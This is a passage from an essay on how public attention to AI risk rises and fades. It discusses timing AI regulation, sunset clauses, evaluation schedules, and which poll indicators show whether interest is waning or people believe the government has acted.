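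In the thermostat model, unlike in Downs's cycle, the public loses interest for a good reason, and repealing the law would bring the demand back. But the model works only if people know roughly what the government has done. They can't measure how strict AI rules are or how great the danger is, so they may respond to an announcement as though it were a law. A company pledge could then remove much of the pressure for regulation.

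The White House accord of 29 September doesn't seem to have had that effect immediately. In an AP poll that came out nine days later, about eight in ten adults still said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question is a poor test because people could keep giving the same answer however strict the rules became. The Economist/YouGov question about whether to increase or decrease regulation is a better test because people answer it by comparing the regulation they want with what they have.

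### Acting while attention is high

Someone planning a slowdown should therefore begin with whatever depends most on public pressure. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe American policy as long periods of stability broken by bursts of change in which governments create new programmes and end old ones. Congress is much more likely to create an AI regulator, give it a budget and guarantee evaluators access to unreleased models during a burst than after one. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that officials and organised interests mostly determine policy once public attention is low. The 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act could leave companies negotiating the details with the regulator when few voters are paying attention.

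Uncertainty about how long public attention will last complicates the case for treating a new rule as an experiment that expires after a year unless Congress renews it. If attention had faded by then, the companies under the rule might be the only ones lobbying on the vote. The rule could instead continue unless Congress voted to end it, but then a harmful rule could survive because attention had faded. A compromise would be to require a public vote on a fixed date, with an independent report on the rule's effects a month before.

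Fixed dates could also help people learn. Climate change has tended to return to the news around major conferences, which happen whether or not there is a disaster. Evaluators could publish results for all the leading models on the same day every three months, in language a newspaper could print. Organisers of a minipublic would need to start recruiting at once, because assemblies take a long time. Journalists and researchers should also publish their best explanations early, before people adopt their party's position.

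The planner would then need to know whether interest was fading, and why. One poll can't show this, so pollsters should ask the same questions every month, starting before the slowdown. They should include an open question about the country's most important problem and a short quiz about AI.

| What to track | If people are losing interest | If people think the government has acted |
|---|---|---|
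| Share naming AI as the top problem | Falls even without a new law | Falls soon after a law or a well-publicised pledge |
| Support for more regulation than now | Stays high, but few people act on it | Falls |
| Knowledge of what the rules require | Low, and not rising | Higher, if the law caused the change |
| Searches and news after a new incident | Each rise is smaller and shorter than the last | A large rise, because the incident suggests that the rules failed |
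| Response if the government weakens the rules | Little reaction | Support for regulation rises again |

The quiz matters most when support for regulation falls. If people can describe the new rules accurately, their satisfaction deserves respect, and a planner has no reason to alarm them again. If most of them mistake a voluntary pledge for a binding law, somebody needs to correct them while there is still time to pass such a law.
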